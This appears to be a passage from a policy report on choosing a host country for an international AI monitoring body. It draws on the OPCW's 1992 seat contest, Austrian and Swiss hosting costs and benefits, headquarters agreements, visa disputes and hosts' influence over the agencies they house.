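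The Netherlands was a full member of the Conference, while Austria and Switzerland were observers with no say in its decisions. Neutral countries could be members, as Sweden was. The Dutch had also put years of work into the treaty, including trial inspections at industrial and military sites.

The Dutch Foreign Ministry had set aside no money for a bid. In August 1990 the Defence Ministry promised up to 35 million guilders if the bid succeeded. The Ministry of Economic Affairs added six million and the city of The Hague two million. The total was worth about $24 million at the exchange rate the OPCW's founders used in early 1993. The city had high unemployment and poor finances, but its leaders hoped more international organizations would bring prestige and income.

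In 1991 the Dutch government began to doubt the candidacy. According to Rio Praaning, a lobbyist it had hired, the foreign minister wanted to withdraw and the mayor, Ad Havermans, argued for continuing. The ministry cancelled Praaning's contract to save money, and the city then paid him for a time. Praaning had reason to favour Havermans, who had kept him on, but van de Wijngaard confirmed the city's payments in the ministry's archives.

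### Courting the negotiators

Praaning's September 1991 plan focused on the Group of 21, a bloc of mostly non-aligned developing countries that made up about half the Conference. Prime Minister Ruud Lubbers had asked him to secure the American vote, and Praaning asked in reply how many votes the United States had. Many countries in the group had Muslim majorities, so the campaigners mentioned that The Hague had 27 mosques.

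The heads of several delegations had visited The Hague that August and toured the Prins Maurits Laboratory, a Dutch research centre that had worked on international investigations of chemical warfare since the 1970s. Praaning recalled that the organizers told the pilot of the flight back to announce that he was in a hurry because Geneva's airport allowed no flights after seven in the evening. Amsterdam's airport, by contrast, operated around the clock, which would help inspectors who had to leave at short notice.

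The candidates also lobbied the larger powers. The Dutch ambassador in London delivered an aide-memoire, a short diplomatic note, on 26 November 1991, and Austria's foreign minister handed over a memorandum on 3 February 1992. A British minister gave both dates in answer to a parliamentary question about all approaches concerning the seat, printed in Hansard (1992). He mentioned none from Switzerland. The Swiss may have felt less need to campaign in other capitals because the negotiators were already in Geneva.

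According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons*, the member states had told their negotiating committee on 21 January to aim for a final agreement that year, so the contest now had a likely end date. Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador, took charge of the seat question as "Friend of the Chair", a diplomat who handles one issue on the chair's behalf. The three governments received 92 questions on 12 March and submitted their answers on 28 April.

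Austria flew the negotiators to Vienna to see what it offered. The Dutch flew them to The Hague, on a plane with bid logos on its seats, for a symposium on 8 and 9 May about the OPCW's first five years. On 18 May Wagenmakers presented a second bid book, *The Hague: For All Practical Purposes*. All three candidates made their final presentations in Geneva on 2 June, and the Dutch sent the mayor and the director of the Prins Maurits Laboratory.

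### The three offers

The Christian Science Monitor's *Anti-Chemical-Weapons Group Seeking a Home* compared the bids in May 1992. It gave the main Austrian terms but no financial terms for Geneva. The Dutch terms are known in much more detail because the states that signed the convention later attached them to a founding document.

| | Vienna | Geneva | The Hague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent building | New building at Austria's expense | No terms reported | New "Peace Tower", rent-free for three years |
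| Interim offices | Provided | No terms reported | 3,300 square metres, free for up to five years |
| Laboratory | Contribution to building one | No terms reported | Free data and training from an existing laboratory; other work at cost |
| Running costs | No terms reported | No terms reported | Energy and maintenance paid for up to eight years |
| Impartiality | Neutral, outside NATO, closer to the East than Switzerland | Worldwide symbol of neutrality | NATO member; stressed its record as a host |

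Austria may well have made the better offer on the building. After the three rent-free years, the Dutch would charge a guaranteed $250 per square metre a year, adjusted for inflation, or $4.5 million a year if the OPCW took all 18,000 square metres on offer. Jan Hoekema, who coordinated the bid at the Dutch Foreign Ministry, recalled that his team did not expect to beat Vienna or Geneva on money alone, so it emphasized the country's position and reputation.

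The Dutch had a stronger case than Austria on the laboratory. Austria offered to help build one and could point to the IAEA's technical expertise, but that expertise was in nuclear material. The Dutch already had the Prins Maurits Laboratory, with chemists, reference data and experience with chemical weapons. Dutch officials also claimed that the Netherlands was one of the cheapest countries in Europe, which mattered to the member states because they would be paying the staff.

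### How the delegations chose

Bob Lagerwaard, the city official on the campaign team, remembered questions about tax-free cars and how many Filipino au pairs staff could employ. The Dutch asked friendly delegations to raise points on which The Hague had a good answer, and Lagerwaard assumed the other candidates did the same.

It is not clear how the delegations reached their decision. Van de Wijngaard writes that each member of the Conference could vote, but the only results in her thesis come from an interview with Lagerwaard, who put The Hague's share at 65 percent at one point and three-quarters at another. With about 40 members, that would be roughly 26 or 30 votes. The Conference takes its formal decisions by consensus, so he was probably remembering an informal poll, after which the losing side agreed not to object.

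If his lower figure is right, Praaning's strategy had at least some success. States outside the Group of 21 had about 19 votes, so even if all of them had supported The Hague, it would have needed at least seven more from inside the group.

Delegations could also have traded votes on the seat for other posts, but there is no good evidence that they did. A chairman's paper from the Conference on Disarmament shows that they had not fully agreed on the membership of the Executive Council by 26 June, a week after the seat decision. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1993) records that in February 1993 the signatories reached an understanding that if the head of the provisional secretariat came from a developed country, the first director-general should come from a developing one. They appointed Kenyon to head the provisional secretariat, and José Bustani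 of Brazil became director-general in 1997. But they reached that understanding nearly eight months after choosing the seat, and the report does not connect the two.

The available evidence therefore cannot establish why The Hague won. Lagerwaard attributed the win to the best offer and the strongest substance, which is hard to reconcile with Hoekema's view of the money. The most plausible explanation is that the Dutch offered enough money to stay in the contest, then gained from their place in the negotiations, their laboratory and their attention to countries that other Western governments might have neglected. That would fit Groen's findings about later contests.

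### The promises in the founding resolution

A bidder has less reason to be generous once it has won. The states that signed the convention in Paris protected themselves against this by annexing the Dutch commitments to the resolution they adopted on 13 January 1993, which created the preparatory commission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission* reproduces the text. Diplomats had prepared part of the package the previous summer. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, dated 10 August 1992, already included a text on setting up the commission.

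The Dutch committed to giving the commission a modern five-storey office near the Peace Palace, with room for 200 people, for up to five years. They would pay for rent, parking, maintenance, heating, electricity, water, carpets and partitions. They would then provide the Peace Tower beside the Central Station, with 110 parking places, and pay the same kinds of costs for three more years. Throughout the eight years, the organization could use a conference room for about 170 delegations free of charge.

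The Prins Maurits Laboratory would give the organization free access to its database of chemical measurements and provide free training for 100 to 150 candidate inspectors, mainly from developing countries. The training offer was useful with the Group of 21 because it gave its members' nationals a better chance of being hired. The laboratory could also analyse samples and develop equipment, but the organization would pay the full cost.

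Other commitments concerned the staff. The government would exempt them from Dutch social security if the organization set up a comparable scheme. Employees arriving from abroad could each import one car tax-free and sell it tax-free after a year. Spouses and other family members could work freely if they were citizens of a European Community country. Others could work only if the labour market allowed it, which was a serious limitation for an agency that would recruit worldwide.

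Senior staff would receive full diplomatic privileges. Ambassadors heading national delegations would receive the title of Permanent Representative and the privileges of an ambassador to the Netherlands. This partly made up for The Hague's shortage of permanent missions.

The annex also protected the host. The bid applied only if the organization was to stay in The Hague for as long as it existed. The Dutch government or the suppliers would still own the buildings and furniture. In return for free furniture and equipment, the organization would buy its office supplies and service contracts at normal prices from a supplier chosen by the city.

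### Why it mattered to write them down

The resolution required the commission to base its draft of the headquarters agreement on these commitments, though the two sides could add other points if both agreed. A Dutch official who wanted to offer less would have had to justify departing from a text that every signatory had approved. The organization's negotiators could not easily overstate what the host had promised.

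The wording still left some room for dispute. The Dutch said outright that they would supply the interim office, but said only that space in the Peace Tower was "foreseen" and that the laboratory "could" analyse samples. The resolution was also not a treaty, so its force probably depended more on Dutch reputation than on any court.

By contrast, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court names The Hague as the seat but does not include the Dutch bid. Harry Verweij, a Dutch diplomat who helped set up the court, told van de Wijngaard that the bid book did not settle the terms. Rent became contentious as soon as it was clear that the court would open, and he said that people always want more. This is only one comparison, and the court was a different kind of organization with different needs, but it suggests that a bid book alone leaves both sides plenty to argue about later.

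### How far the Dutch kept their word

The commission first met in The Hague from 8 to 12 February 1993, less than a month after the signing ceremony. Its first three-month budget of $1.8 million had no line for rent, energy or furniture, which suggests that the Dutch were paying for the offices as promised. More than half the money went on conference services, because the free meeting room did not include interpreters and translators. The commission handed over to the OPCW in May 1997, within the five-year limit.

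The Dutch gave up the planned site for the permanent headquarters, beside the Central Station, and put the building on the Johan de Wittlaan instead. The annex envisaged that the building would be available before the agency's main work began, but Queen Beatrix opened it on 20 May 1998, more than a year after the convention took effect. The delay may not have been the host's fault, because the Dutch had said that construction could start only when the organization knew how much space it needed, and the commission was still asking for recommendations on that in February 1993.

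It is less clear how many inspectors the Prins Maurits Laboratory trained for free. The promises on immunities and taxes led to the 1997 headquarters agreement.

The losing candidates accepted the result. Austria and Switzerland signed the convention and attended the commission's first session. In June 2013 officials from The Hague, Geneva and Vienna visited the agency together to look for ways the three cities could cooperate, according to the OPCW (2013).

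### Neutrality after the Cold War

In 1992, the Christian Science Monitor reported Austrian officials as saying that Vienna would be the most impartial site. Austria had made much the same argument in 1956, but it carried much less weight by June 1992. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had dissolved almost a year earlier, and the Soviet Union six months earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and observers now doubted whether Russia had the money and technology to do it.

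The remaining disputes in the negotiations no longer divided East from West, so a host city between the two offered little help in settling them. In May 1992 the hardest question was how much access inspectors should have during challenge inspections. China wanted to keep some places closed to all inspections, while others wanted inspectors to be able to go anywhere at any time. The United States had also wanted unlimited access but had moved towards a compromise.

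Dutch membership of NATO had become acceptable, but it was not an advantage. For governments that distrusted NATO, The Hague's record as a place where opposing states brought legal disputes could partly make up for the country's lack of neutrality. The International Court of Justice had sat there since 1946, and since the early 1980s a tribunal in the city had been settling claims between Iran and the United States, which had no diplomatic relations.

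Geneva and The Hague competed again for the secretariat of a planned agreement to strengthen the ban on biological weapons. The Swiss ambassador called Geneva "the logical location", according to Swissinfo's *Geneva bids to become home of new biological weapons agency*. Lagerwaard believed that The Hague would have won, but the Bush administration rejected the agreement in 2001 and the secretariat was never set up. The contest is therefore weak evidence about neutrality, but it shows that cities take a risk when they bid for a body before the major powers have agreed to it.

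The 1992 decision is a limited guide to choosing a host for the AI monitoring body, because governments chose The Hague during an unusually good period in relations between the largest holders of chemical weapons. The Netherlands might have found it much harder to win the OPCW ten years earlier, or today. The United States and China are now rivals in AI, and either might object to a host allied with the other.

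The choice has nevertheless outlasted the conditions that made it possible. Article VIII, paragraph 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention places the headquarters in "The Hague, Kingdom of the Netherlands". Changing that would take an amendment, which a majority of all member states must vote for and none may vote against, so the Netherlands alone could block a move. Russia's relations with NATO countries have since collapsed, and Russian intelligence officers targeted the OPCW's headquarters in 2018, but the Russian government has no practical way to move the agency to a neutral country.

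## What the host pays, earns and must grant

Organizations rarely move their headquarters, even when no treaty fixes the seat, so the terms they agree with a host at the start can last for decades. The host provides buildings, money and legal protection. In return it gets the organization's spending, some prestige and possibly some influence.

### What Austria and Switzerland pay

Austria's biggest single expense was the Vienna International Centre. In early 1967 the government offered the IAEA and UNIDO a permanent home on 16 hectares beside the Danube, and work on the office towers began in April 1973. During construction the IAEA reported in *The Agency's Permanent Headquarters in the Donaupark* that building was expected to cost 6.8 billion schillings and financing another 6.2 billion. The total is about €945 million at Austria's later euro conversion rate, not adjusted for inflation.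 The federal government took on 65 per cent and the city of Vienna 35 per cent, and the city also gave the land.

In 1979 the organizations moved in on a 99-year lease at one schilling a year, according to *Over 4,000 employees from more than 100 countries work from Vienna*, by the UN Information Service in Vienna. The rent for the whole lease comes to about €7. The tenants do pay for upkeep and running costs, according to *Vienna*, an Austrian government brochure from the mid-2010s.

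Many Austrians objected to the expense. In 1982 more than 1.3 million of them, about a quarter of the electorate, signed a petition against building a large conference centre next to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. The government built it anyway, and it opened in 1987.

The Swiss government prefers to lend, giving interest-free loans to a foundation, FIPOI, that builds and maintains offices for international organizations. For the new headquarters of the International Organization for Migration, the federal government is lending CHF 44.7 million for up to 50 years and the canton of Geneva is contributing CHF 21.6 million, according to Immo-Invest's *Parliament approves new IOM headquarters in Geneva*. That covers about two-thirds of the cost.

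On 20 June 2025 the Swiss government announced a further CHF 269 million for Geneva, because several states had cut or suspended their payments to the agencies there. The Swiss Federal Council's *The Federal Council is investing a quarter of a billion Swiss francs* (2025) lists the parts:

- CHF 21.5 million in urgent support for 2025
- CHF 130.4 million for 2026 to 2029
- CHF 38.7 million in loan repayments that some organizations can postpone
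- a CHF 78 million interest-free loan to FIPOI, over 50 years, for renovations

The loan and the postponed repayments make up 43 per cent of the package. Switzerland expects to get that money back but gives up the interest. At 1 per cent, with equal yearly repayments, the interest on the CHF 78 million would come to about CHF 20 million over the 50 years. Parliament later approved CHF 122.6 million for 2026 to 2029, a little less than the government had requested, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland raises funding for International Geneva*. This was still generous at a time when the federal government was cutting back elsewhere, as the Swiss foreign ministry noted in *Federal measures for International Geneva* (2026).

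### What they earn

In the *Vienna* brochure, the Austrian government claimed a net gain of more than €500 million a year and about 10,000 jobs. It named no study and did not say which costs it had subtracted.

Two later studies for the Austrian foreign ministry are more open about their methods. *Die ökonomischen Effekte internationaler Organisationen in Österreich* (Kluge and Schnabl, 2020) was produced at the Institute for Advanced Studies in Vienna. *Die regionalwirtschaftlichen Wirkungen Internationaler Organisationen in Österreich* (Streicher and Burton, 2024), produced at the economic research institute WIFO, is an update of that study. Both pairs of researchers added up what the organizations, diplomatic missions, conferences and international schools spend in Austria. They assumed that foreign staff send about 23 per cent of their pay abroad, then traced the remaining spending through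 suppliers, and through the shops and landlords that the staff and the suppliers' employees pay.

| Estimate | Economic output a year | Jobs | Taxes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian government, mid-2010s | Over €500 million, "net" | About 10,000 | Not given |
| Kluge and Schnabl, for 2019 | €1.35 billion | 18,940 | €527 million |
| Streicher and Burton, for 2023 | €1.7 billion | 19,800 | €785 million |
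| Swiss government, for Geneva, 2025 | CHF 4 billion | Not given | Not given |

Most of the increase between 2019 and 2023 was inflation. Austrian prices rose by 21.9 per cent in those years, so real output grew by only about 3 per cent.

The two studies measure gross effects. Streicher and Burton argue that the money comes largely from abroad and so does not displace other spending in Austria. That is a fair point about the money, but this kind of model also treats the workers as if they would otherwise have had no job, and many of Vienna's interpreters, builders and caterers would have found other customers. The totals also include the organizations' own payrolls. Kluge and Schnabl found that the sector that gained most was the international organizations and diplomatic missions themselves.

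Austria's costs include tax refunds, rent subsidies and security. Streicher and Burton think security is the largest of these but could hardly estimate it. They are still certain that a full calculation would show a large net benefit. They are probably right that hosting pays, since €785 million a year in taxes leaves plenty of room for error. But the totals don't account for what else the government could have done with its money. The 13 billion schillings for the Vienna International Centre could have paid for housing or railways, which would also have created jobs and tax revenue.

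The case for hosting is weaker for Vienna than for Austria. The city paid more than a third of the centre's cost, but it receives only about €32 million of the €527 million in taxes, according to a City of Vienna publication. It does get most of the jobs and business. The same publication lists the city's share of the extra output as €483 million, but in Kluge and Schnabl's study that figure is the share of Austria's other provinces, and Vienna's share is nearly twice as large.

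*Host Country Austria*, an earlier UN publication issued by UNIS Vienna for the centre's 25th anniversary, put the organizations' and missions' contribution to indirect taxes at €45.5 million a year. The estimates in the later studies are more than ten times as high, largely because they include taxes of all kinds, paid all along the supply chain.

The Swiss Federal Council compared CHF 4 billion in annual output with the nearly CHF 2 billion that the foreign ministry had spent on international Geneva over the previous four years. That is about eight francs of output for every franc spent, but the ratio doesn't measure Switzerland's return on hosting. The spending covers only one ministry and includes donations to the agencies, some of which Switzerland would presumably make wherever they were based. The output is economic activity, of which the government collects only a part.

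An AI monitoring body would bring in much less. In 2023 the IAEA had 2,564 staff in Austria and spent €368 million there, about a third of the total for all the organizations. The CTBTO had 293 staff and spent €71 million. An AI body of the CTBTO's size would add about 6 per cent to the organizations' spending in Austria, which would be welcome but would hardly justify building another centre in Vienna to house it.

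### What a host must grant

A host also gives up some of its authority. The IAEA published its 1957 agreement with Austria in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959). The OPCW's member states approved its agreement with the Netherlands on 14 May 1997, about two weeks after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect (OPCW, 1997). The Dutch agreement repeats much of the Austrian wording, but the differences would be useful to anyone drafting an agreement for an AI body.

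Austrian officials need the director-general's consent to enter the IAEA's headquarters on duty, and so does anyone delivering court papers there. Austrian law still applies inside the building unless it conflicts with a rule the IAEA has made to do its work. If Austria and the IAEA disagree about whether the two conflict, the IAEA's rule stands until arbitrators decide. The Dutch accepted the same arrangement for the OPCW. Neither agency may shelter people who are avoiding arrest.

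The IAEA's records are also off limits to the host, wherever they are. The Dutch agreement extends this protection to the OPCW's samples and equipment and counts computer data among its records. An AI body would need at least this level of protection, because its most sensitive possessions would be copies of models, test results and the machines that hold them. Where public authorities supply electricity or control its price, both hosts must also provide it at no more than the lowest rates their own government offices pay. This costs a host little for an office building, but it could become expensive if an AI body ran a large computing centre.

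Austria must help delegates, staff and experts enter and stay in the country. It must issue their visas free and as quickly as possible, and it cannot keep them out because of anything they do in their official role. These duties apply even if Austria has no diplomatic relations with their government. They also cover accredited journalists and other people the IAEA invites on official business. The Dutch agreement leaves out journalists, but its duty to admit people is a little stronger, because the Netherlands must "facilitate and allow" entry for the people it covers, whatever their nationality, whereas Austria promised only to facilitate it. Neither agreement sets a deadline for issuing a visa, so a host could delay the visa of anyone it wanted to keep out.

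Only the OPCW agreement has a clause for inspectors. Inspectors on a mission may leave and re-enter the Netherlands with their equipment and samples by any means of transport, and the Dutch must give them priority at customs and security checks where appropriate. They must still follow Dutch rules when transporting toxic chemicals.

Goods that either agency imports or exports for official purposes are exempt from the host's restrictions on such trade. An AI body would want the same exemption for chips and model files, but its host could lift only its own restrictions. If American export controls stopped a company from sending a model to Vienna, an Austrian exemption would not help. A host also cannot protect an organization from other actions by foreign governments. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court in The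 Hague, and the Dutch could not prevent it.

Both agencies may send coded messages and use couriers and sealed bags with diplomatic protection. Austria also promised not to censor, intercept or otherwise interfere with the IAEA's official communications. The Dutch agreement makes the OPCW's communications inviolable and lists software among the protected material, but it doesn't mention interception.

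The IAEA and its property are exempt from all taxes, but Austria may refund the tax on purchases in lump sums and need not refund it on small purchases. The OPCW can reclaim Dutch value-added tax on regular purchases and on any invoice above 500 guilders. Salaries at both agencies are exempt from local income tax, and senior staff have roughly the status of diplomats. Spouses and family members of OPCW employees can get work permits for as long as the employee stays. This improved on the Dutch bid, which would have let many of them work only if the labour market allowed it.

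In both agreements, the host promises the organization any better terms it gives to another intergovernmental organization. This makes generous terms more expensive for a country that already hosts such organizations. If Austria offered AI specialists unusually good tax or residence terms to attract them from private companies, the IAEA could ask for the same terms for its own much larger staff. A country with no international organizations could offer those terms to the AI body alone.

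Three arbitrators settle disputes that the two sides cannot resolve themselves. Each side picks one, and those two choose the chair. The 1957 text provides no remedy if one side never names its arbitrator. Under the Dutch agreement, the other side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment after two months, and the tribunal's decision is final and binding. Neither text covers what happens to a visa during the dispute, so a delegate whom the host has refused would have to wait outside the country until the dispute is settled.

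Austria can also take precautions for its own security, but if these would affect the agreement, it must approach the IAEA and the two must agree on the measures. The Dutch agreement has no such clause.

### When a host refuses entry

The United States made similar promises to the UN in a headquarters agreement, which the General Assembly approved in October 1947 in its resolution *Agreement between the United Nations and the United States of America* (1947). American authorities may not impede travel to headquarters by member states' representatives, UN officials or people the UN has invited on official business, whatever relations Washington has with their governments. Visas must be free and issued as quickly as possible.

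When Congress authorized the UN headquarters agreement, it added a reservation. This preserved the United States' right to protect its security and to control the entry of foreigners to any territory other than the headquarters district and its immediate vicinity. American governments have relied on the reservation to refuse people entry on security grounds. UN lawyers reply that the agreement contains no security exception, and that even the reservation excludes the headquarters district, where the delegates are going.

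The best-known refusal came in November 1988, when Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), wanted to address the General Assembly. He had spoken there in 1974, but this time Secretary of State George Shultz denied him a visa, arguing that parts of the PLO had carried out terrorism against Americans and that Arafat knew of and condoned it. The UN's legal counsel concluded that the United States had to admit him because the Assembly had invited the PLO to take part as an observer. The Assembly voted 151 to 2 to deplore the refusal and moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December.

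The United States did something similar at the end of August 2025, shortly before several Western governments recognized a Palestinian state at the UN. The State Department denied or revoked the visas of about 80 Palestinian officials, including President Mahmoud Abbas. It accused the PLO and the Palestinian Authority of breaking their commitments and undermining the prospects for peace, partly by taking their case against Israel to international courts. It exempted the staff of the Palestinian mission in New York and said this met its obligations under the headquarters agreement. The Palestinian leadership said the decision breached that agreement. The General Assembly voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video.

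Shultz had at least cited security. In 2025 the United States objected largely to Palestinian diplomacy, and that objection is much harder to fit into a reservation about protecting the United States. A host's promise to admit delegates regardless of its relations with their governments means very little if it may refuse them because it dislikes those governments' policies.

Arbitration has not solved the problem. In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the PLO's mission to the UN. The UN asked for arbitration under the headquarters agreement, but the American government declined. In April 1988 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the United States was obliged to arbitrate, but no tribunal ever met. The mission stayed open because an American judge ruled that the law did not apply to it.

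Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW seems to have had a comparable dispute with its host over delegates. In 2023 Austria admitted Russian members of parliament for an OSCE meeting even though they were under EU sanctions. The Dutch government has also protected an international organization from Dutch courts. In 2015 judges in The Hague ordered the European Patent Office, which has a large branch just outside the city, to respect its staff unions' rights. The Dutch justice minister told bailiffs not to enforce the ruling, and in 2017 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the office's immunity. The unions had reason to be unhappy, but the minister's intervention suggests that the government was not seeking leverage over the office.

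Austria's promises on visas closely resemble the American ones, so the hosts' circumstances explain this contrast better than the wording of their agreements. Austria and the Netherlands have fewer quarrels with other members than the United States does, and they depend much more on being known as reliable hosts. The United States can refuse a delegate knowing that the UN is very unlikely to leave New York.

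The UN worked around both visa refusals, by moving a debate in 1988 and by using video in 2025. An AI body could also move some board meetings or hold them by video, but it could not so easily do without a Chinese or American evaluator who had to examine secret material on the premises. Its headquarters agreement should therefore set a deadline for visas, and perhaps let the person in while arbitrators consider any objection.

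### Leaving a seat

How easily an organization can leave affects how well its host has to treat it. The OPCW cannot credibly threaten to leave, because the Chemical Weapons Convention names The Hague as its seat, and the Netherlands could block an amendment. The IAEA is freer to leave because its agreement with Austria keeps the headquarters in Vienna unless the IAEA decides to move it, and Austria cannot veto that decision.

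UNCITRAL's draft statute for its advisory centre on investment disputes combines the two approaches. The statute would name the city, but a governing committee could move the headquarters, temporarily or permanently, if exceptional circumstances made the location unsuitable for the centre's work. A similar clause for an AI body could cover a host that kept refusing visas or had joined one side of a conflict. The clause would need a clear voting rule, because otherwise any group of members that disliked a report could campaign to move the office.

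A host government will hesitate to spend hundreds of millions on a building if the tenant can leave after a few years, which is why the Dutch offered their terms only for an organization that would stay permanently. An AI body that wanted the freedom to move might have to accept a plainer building or pay more rent.

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is the clearest case of an organization that left for better terms. It moved its headquarters from Geneva to Vienna in 1965. Groen, citing a history of Geneva's international role, attributes the move to Austria's offer of complete diplomatic and tax privileges for the staff. She gives the episode only a sentence, so other reasons may have played a part. Such privileges cost a treasury little, and Austria has continued to benefit. In 2023 OPEC and its development fund, which is also based in Vienna, had 347 employees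 and spent €85 million in Austria. But in December 1975 gunmen led by the terrorist known as Carlos the Jackal stormed OPEC's headquarters, killed three people and took the oil ministers hostage. Streicher and Burton found costs of this kind very hard to estimate.

Hosts can also push an organization out. In 2019 the Austrian parliament, because of Saudi Arabia's human-rights record, called on the government to close a Vienna centre for dialogue between religions that the kingdom had founded and largely paid for. The centre had 71 staff at the time and moved to Lisbon in 2022. An AI body would be harder to push out because it would have many more members, but its host's voters might still turn against it if it became associated with an unpopular government.

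### The competition for Geneva's posts

Most departures are partial, unlike OPEC's. According to Groen, organizations moved about 21 departments out of Geneva between 2008 and 2013 but kept their headquarters there. The departments were mostly computing, logistics and finance offices, and they went to cheaper cities such as Budapest, Manila and Nairobi. Switzerland later set aside CHF 117 million for 2016 to 2019 to strengthen Geneva's position.

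The current competition to host international agencies began when their funding suddenly fell. In 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid, began withdrawing from the World Health Organization and stopped paying several UN bodies, while other governments also cut their contributions. Agencies in expensive Geneva had to cut jobs or find cheaper offices, and rival hosts saw an opportunity. Unicef, for instance, is moving hundreds of posts to cities including Rome.

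In the Financial Times article that Swissinfo republished, a Swiss official said some governments have offered a fixed sum for every person an agency moves to their city, and called this "blatant poaching". Other governments are building on a city's speciality, such as health in Lyon or the environment in Bonn. Swiss officials see Qatar as the strongest challenger in the Gulf, because it makes generous offers and has a record as a mediator.

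Austrian estimates suggest why a government might offer a payment for each post it attracts. Streicher and Burton's estimate of €785 million in taxes, divided by the 7,293 people who work for the organizations, comes to about €108,000 a year per post. One more post probably brings in much less, since the total includes taxes connected with embassies, conferences and schools that would exist without that post. But even a fraction of €108,000 a year would soon cover a one-off payment.

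Geneva has responded with local money on top of the federal package. The canton and the Wilsdorf Foundation, which owns Rolex, have created a CHF 50 million fund to support the city's international organizations over five years. The canton has set aside another CHF 10 million for NGOs, and the city is adding CHF 2 million.

The founders of an AI body will therefore have a choice of eager hosts, and will probably get better terms than they would have a few years ago. They should ask for visa deadlines, free premises and an exit clause before they choose. Geneva's experience also suggests that other cities will later offer to take some of the staff. A city that loses the headquarters can still bid for the laboratory, the training centre or the finance department, and an agency short of money will find it hard to refuse.

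## How much influence the host gains over the agency

A government may offer generous terms because it expects influence over the agency in return. Johnson thought many hosts hoped for this, and other states worry about it when a powerful country bids. Influence could mean votes on the governing board, jobs for the host's citizens, easy access to decision-makers, or a say in what the agency does with the host's money. Austria and the Netherlands have gained much more in some of these areas than in others.

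### Seats on the governing board

Neither treaty gives the host a seat on the governing board. Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board of Governors designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no member among those ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference elects 22 more members for two-year terms, mostly by region, and most of them cannot be re-elected for the next term.

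The IAEA's founders could have given the host a stronger claim to a seat on the Board. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the disputes over the Board's membership, describes an American draft statute of 1955 under which the conference would take account of members' contributions of "services, equipment, facilities and information" when it filled the elected seats. A government that gave the agency a building could have based a claim on that clause, but the final Statute mentions only fair representation of the regions. States were still arguing about the Board's size in the 1960s, and none of the rival plans Mayhew describes from 1961 and 1970 reserved a seat for Austria. Governments claimed places because they had advanced nuclear programmes, mined uranium or came from a neglected region.

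Austria did not join the Board until 1965, eight years after the agency came to Vienna. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets Austria, Republic of* lists nine periods of service totalling 16 years. The agency publishes the same information for other small European countries in *Country Factsheets Switzerland (Swiss Confederation)*, *Country Factsheets Denmark, Kingdom of* and *Country Factsheets Finland, Republic of*.

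| Country | Bid for the IAEA's seat in 1956 | First joined the Board | Years on the Board by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Won | 1965 | 16 |
| Switzerland | Lost | 1963 | 23 |
| Denmark | Lost | 1958 | 21 |
| Finland | None | 1960 | 21 |

Switzerland and Denmark both wanted to host the agency but lost to Austria. If hosting helped a country onto the Board, Austria should have served longer than either of them, but it has served less. The Swiss and Finnish governments may have tried harder for a vote on the Board because their countries have nuclear power stations, but that cannot explain Denmark's longer service, since Denmark has none.

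The gap does not prove that hosting hurts a country's chances either. Western European states sit on the Board in a fixed rotation, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, and a government whose diplomats can follow the agency every day may be less eager to take its turn. The General Conference elected Austria and Switzerland to the Board on the same day in 2020 (IAEA, 2020). Because the Board picks its chair from its own members, Austria has also been ineligible to chair it in about three years out of four.

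The Netherlands has no guaranteed seat at the OPCW. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives Western European and other states ten of the Executive Council's 41 seats, and five of those ten normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries. According to Belgium's foreign ministry, the United States, Britain, China, India and Japan sit more regularly because of their chemical industries. Other members rotate every two years, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*.

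There seems to be no published count of the Netherlands' terms on the OPCW's Executive Council. Even a high number would be hard to attribute to hosting, because the country has one of Europe's larger chemical industries and could claim extra terms on that ground.

One item on the Council's agenda in March 2026 was a report from the Committee on Relations with the Host Country (OPCW, 2026). Committees of this kind usually handle practical complaints about matters such as visas and taxes, so they give members a way to press the host.

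No Austrian has led the IAEA, and no Dutch citizen has led the OPCW. The American embassy did suggest an Austrian, Karl Gruber, for the IAEA post in 1957.

### Jobs for the host's citizens

Both treaties require the director-general to hire on merit first and then to recruit from as wide a geographical area as possible. The IAEA must also consider what each member contributes. Neither treaty sets aside posts for the host's citizens or limits how many they may hold.

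The type of job matters more than these rules. Both agencies follow the usual UN practice of recruiting professionals worldwide and hiring secretaries, clerks and other support staff locally. Austrians at the IAEA and Dutch citizens at the OPCW therefore probably hold a much larger share of the support posts than of the professional ones.

Support staff prepare meetings, handle papers and keep the building running, but they do not decide what goes into an inspection report. They can still gain some informal power. The OPCW limits most of its professionals to about seven years' service, so an assistant who has been there for 15 years may understand its procedures better than the head of her unit. Her knowledge is useful to the agency, but she would help the Dutch government only if she broke the rule that staff may not take instructions from any government.

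Under the IAEA's Statute, staff also may not take orders from anyone outside the agency, and "staff" includes guards. An Austrian guard at the entrance therefore may not take orders from the Austrian police. Every member state has also promised not to try to influence the staff. This promise matters most for the host, whose officials have the most opportunities to break it.

Researchers have studied how cities benefit from international organizations much more than how cities affect the organizations. One exception is *Understanding International Organizations’ Headquarters as Ecosystems* (Dairon and Badache, 2021), which draws on 50 interviews in Geneva, most of them with people who worked or had worked for UN organizations. A recruiter at an international NGO said that more applications came from Geneva and neighbouring France than from elsewhere. Many interviewees had moved from one organization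 to another without leaving the area. Badache also found in an earlier study that the UN Secretariat tends to recruit locally.

A local recruit need not be a citizen of the host country. A Kenyan lawyer who has worked for three agencies in Geneva is part of the local labour pool, but hiring her gives the Swiss government no obvious influence. Dairon and Badache's evidence therefore better supports the idea that a city shapes its organizations than the idea that a host government does.

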